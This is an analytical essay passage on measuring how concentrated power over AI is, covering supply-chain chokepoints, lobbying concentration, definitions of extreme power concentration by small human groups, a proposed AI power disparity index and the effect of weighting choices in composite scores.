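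Margins can also compound along the supply chain. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a series of monopolies charges more than a single firm that owns every step would. If a chip designer and a cloud company each add 50 percent to their costs, an initial cost of $100 becomes a price of $225.

### Loss of access

A customer who fears losing a supplier needs to know how much of its own work would stop and for how long. A software company that runs 90 percent of its work on one model and could switch in two days would lose less than two days' work. A chip designer that gets the same share of its packaging from TSMC but needs two years to find an alternative would lose almost two years' output. Akimitsu cites research showing that when natural disasters hit suppliers, their customers lost most where the input was specialised and hard to replace.

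Replacement times differ even among inputs with near-monopoly suppliers. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, but the metal is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment without opening a new mine, which typically takes a decade or more from discovery to first output. One assessment puts the potential supply at five times current production. The obstacle is commercial, because producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived, and new ones would fear the same.

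Counting business ties is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. TSMC ranks low in most of the network rankings by Cen and colleagues. Even their measure for finding chokepoints, which counts an organisation's contacts in other clusters of the network, gives TSMC only 27 in computing hardware, compared with 165 for Nvidia.

Whether to measure concentration by developer or by country depends on who might cut off the supply. Akimitsu's index of frontier model releases in 2025 is about 490 by developer. By country it is at least 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. The low figure is reassuring for a customer who fears that one company will withdraw its service, but not for one who fears an export order, since one government can restrict every developer in its territory.

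Market shares leave out some people who have no access to industrial-scale computing power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that researchers without it may be legally free to study frontier models but unable to reproduce or challenge claims about them. Measuring that problem would require counting the computing power available to universities and independent laboratories.

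### Capture of policy

Spending shows who is trying to influence a decision, access shows who gets a hearing, and outcomes show what changed. None of them is enough alone, because none gives $p_2$ in Dahl's formula, the probability that the outcome would have happened without the actor's intervention.

The HHI of lobbying spending can understate how concentrated political influence is. For the eight companies with large AI businesses, it was about 1,620, which suggests a healthy variety of influence. But if all eight want the same clause in a bill, legislators hear one position backed by $23 million, and the HHI calculated by position is 10,000. An analyst concerned about capture should therefore group spending by what the companies asked for, where the records allow it.

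Estimating what a company stands to gain also helps. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. A company whose profits depend on one pending decision deserves more scrutiny than its past lobbying would suggest.

### Seizure of power by a small group

There is no agreed definition of this last worry yet, as *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* acknowledges. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI give one actor or a small group great power, that they use it to severely disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that others can't contest or reverse it. Hadshar is concerned with a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, even if everyone else lives comfortably. *Extreme power concentration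 a map and research directions* stresses states that no longer answer to their citizens.

The choice of definition affects what to measure. The definition about states calls for measuring governments' control of AI, which company shares do not measure at all. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, even perfect figures on AI concentration would cover little beyond the first condition. Evidence on the other two would include how far armies and police forces had automated their work, and whether voters could still remove their leaders.

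The table's three measures for the first condition correspond to routes that Stead and Hobbs describe. A capability lead gives one actor software that others lack, including models it has not released. Control of compute determines who can run advanced AI at scale. Fogelson and colleagues argue that it can also sustain a lead in abilities that have no upper limit.

Control inside firms matters because leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and AI could reduce that need. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If enough of those people refused to cooperate, they could block a decision. If AI systems did the work, a chief executive might no longer need the agreement of senior staff or a board. Voting rights show who may decide, but a better indicator of control would be how many people could still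 stop a decision from being carried out.

Revenue and usage shares don't show whether one developer could gain decisive power. Six developers with equal shares would have an HHI of 1,667, below the merger agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, yet one of them could still be the first to reach a decisive capability. These are also shares of the AI market rather than of the world economy. According to Hadshar, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, so even a monopoly on today's AI sales would be far from control of the world economy.

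Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates their share at about 55 percent. The error may come from an older figure for all five hyperscalers, which is close to two-thirds. Their 83 percent figure for Nvidia is its share of the value of chips sold. Owners' shares of computing power are a better guide to who could run the most AI.

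### A proposed index of power

An analyst could try to combine all this into one index. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a way to do so for four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They describe the power of group A over group B with six entries, the first four of which are Dahl's dimensions:

$$P_{A \to B} = (\text{bases},\ \text{means},\ \text{scope},\ \text{degree},\ \text{cost to A},\ \text{cost to B})$$

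When a government has power over an AI developer, its legal authority is a base of that power, an export order is a means of using it, and withdrawing a model falls within its scope. The cost to A is whatever the order costs the government, for instance in lawsuits.

The cost to B is less clear, because Kim and colleagues define it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing gives the government more power, whereas a high cost of complying gives it less.

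Four groups make twelve directed pairs with six entries each, or 72 entries in total. Kim and colleagues mention that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the total to 936. That split would be essential for studying concentration among companies. With a single entry for the whole sector, the index would be the same whether one company held all the sector's power or a hundred shared it.

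To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The organisers would recruit people from all four groups and begin with an open discussion of whether the index makes sense. Later rounds would settle which actors to include, what to measure and where to find the data. After each round, participants would see a summary and could revise their answers. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is meant to keep the most prominent experts from dominating, a particular risk when the subject is power and some participants work for the companies under study.

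The method can work on a large scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 AI experts, who placed centralisation of power among the five risks with the most severe expected harms.

Kim and colleagues designed the index but did not calculate it. Their paper covers the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on composite indices, and the version in the October 2025 conference proceedings has the same aim. Nobody appears to have published scores since. Two related projects from late 2025 study different questions. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used questionnaires for academia, civil society, business and government to study how decision-makers influence AI. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an index of whether the people AI affects can influence the companies that provide it.

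### The weighting problem

Calculating a composite would require deciding how much each part counts. If firm X scores 90 on compute, 40 on revenue and 20 on political influence, and firm Y scores 50, 60 and 50, the weights determine which firm ranks higher.

| Method | Firm X | Firm Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 50.0 | 53.3 | Y |
| Average with half the weight on compute | 60.0 | 52.5 | X |
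| Geometric mean with equal weights | 41.6 | 53.1 | Y |

If revenue and influence have the same weight as each other, X takes the lead once compute's weight exceeds about 38 percent. Weighting all three equally gives compute 33 percent, so a small change in judgement reverses the result.

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises uneven scores. A firm that scores zero on any one measure scores zero overall. OpenAI would look nearly powerless on such an index if its compute score depended on the chips it owns, because it rents almost all the chips it uses.

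An analyst can also give an indicator extra weight by accident, by including another that largely duplicates it. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), a comparison of countries, dropped a measure of the power capacity of AI computing clusters because it ranked countries exactly as total training compute did. If an analyst added a duplicate of compute to the example, four equally weighted indicators would give X 60 and Y 52.5. Those are the scores in the table's second row, although the analyst would have described the weights as equal.

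Scores also need a common scale. A popular method gives the lowest holder 0 and the highest 100. If the list includes only Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with 25, 17 and 12.5 percent of AI chips, Microsoft scores 36. Adding Oracle, with 5 percent, raises Microsoft's score to 60 without any change in its holdings. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index for the United States and Chinese regions, avoids this by scoring against fixed anchors. Its weights, such as 20 percent for industry and the economy and 10 percent for AI in science, are still a matter of judgement.

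Weights don't always matter this much. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores countries on their legal powers against misinformation, counting imprisonment five times as heavily as a power to order corrections. Recalculating the index with equal weights gave the same regional pattern. The result in the example depends on the weights because each firm leads on at least one measure. If X led on all three, no choice of positive weights could put Y ahead, so an analyst should check for that before arguing about weights.

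Expert panels can make the choice of weights more orderly, but they can't make it correct. *PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) argues that expert judgement is unavoidable where no data exist to test the weights against. It suggests a panel of AI-simulated experts, which would be awkward for an index of AI companies' power because those companies may have built the models that simulate the experts.

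### One number, several, or the worst?

The main argument for a composite score is that it could attract more attention than separate measures. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which got governments to look at health and education as well as income. A yearly score for AI power might similarly reach legislators who would not read five separate tables. Its weakness is that opposite changes cancel out. Between 2024 and 2026, a rise in the hyperscalers' share of chips could have offset a fall in ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits, leaving the score flat despite two important changes.

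Composite measures can also add up things that work against each other. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which scores countries, includes both private investment in AI and the number of AI laws passed. Counting both may be reasonable for measuring how active a country is, but in an index of companies' power, a law that restrains them should lower the score.

Reporting separate indicators avoids having to decide how much weight to give chips relative to lobbying, and each indicator can be matched to the concern it fits. But a publisher may highlight whichever indicator suits its argument, which probably explains some of the conflicting assessments from 2023 to 2026. Fixing the list in advance and reporting every indicator each time would mostly solve this.

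A weakest-link rule uses only the most concentrated layer. AI needs every step of chip production, so a monopolist at one step can stop the others, however competitive they are. Akimitsu's indices for model use, cloud services, memory, packaging and lithography average about 4,970, but the weakest-link figure is 10,000, the index for lithography.

But this measure would have been 10,000 in every year of the AI boom, so it can't be used to track change. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain, since almost any industry has some narrow component with a single maker. And it leaves out how quickly someone could replace the supplier, which matters most when the concern is access.

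Separate indicators are the best default. The weakest-link rule is also useful for questions about supply, if the analyst reports replacement times with it. A composite is worth publishing only with its weights, its components and a test of whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.

### A checklist for reading a concentration figure

- What does the figure divide up, and is that what you are worried about? A share of tokens can't answer a question about profits.
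- Who counts as a holder? Check whether the analyst separated a laboratory from its parent company, and whether the answer would change if countries were the holders.
- What could a dissatisfied customer switch to? If the alternatives lie outside the market as drawn, the figure exaggerates the leader's power. If the market includes products that customers wouldn't accept, it understates it.
- What happened to "other"? If the analyst left it out of the sum of squares, the HHI is only a lower bound.
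- Is the claim about the level or the trend? For the level, look at the effective number of holders. For the trend, try a different starting date.
- How good are the inputs? Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived from measurements, modelled from stated assumptions, or a proxy. Cloud revenue used in place of computing capacity is a proxy.
- If it is a composite, do two components measure the same thing, and does the ranking survive equal weights?
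- Who published it, and do they own shares in any of the companies?
- What could the largest holder make someone else do with its share? If the analyst doesn't say, the figure describes an unequal distribution and nothing more.
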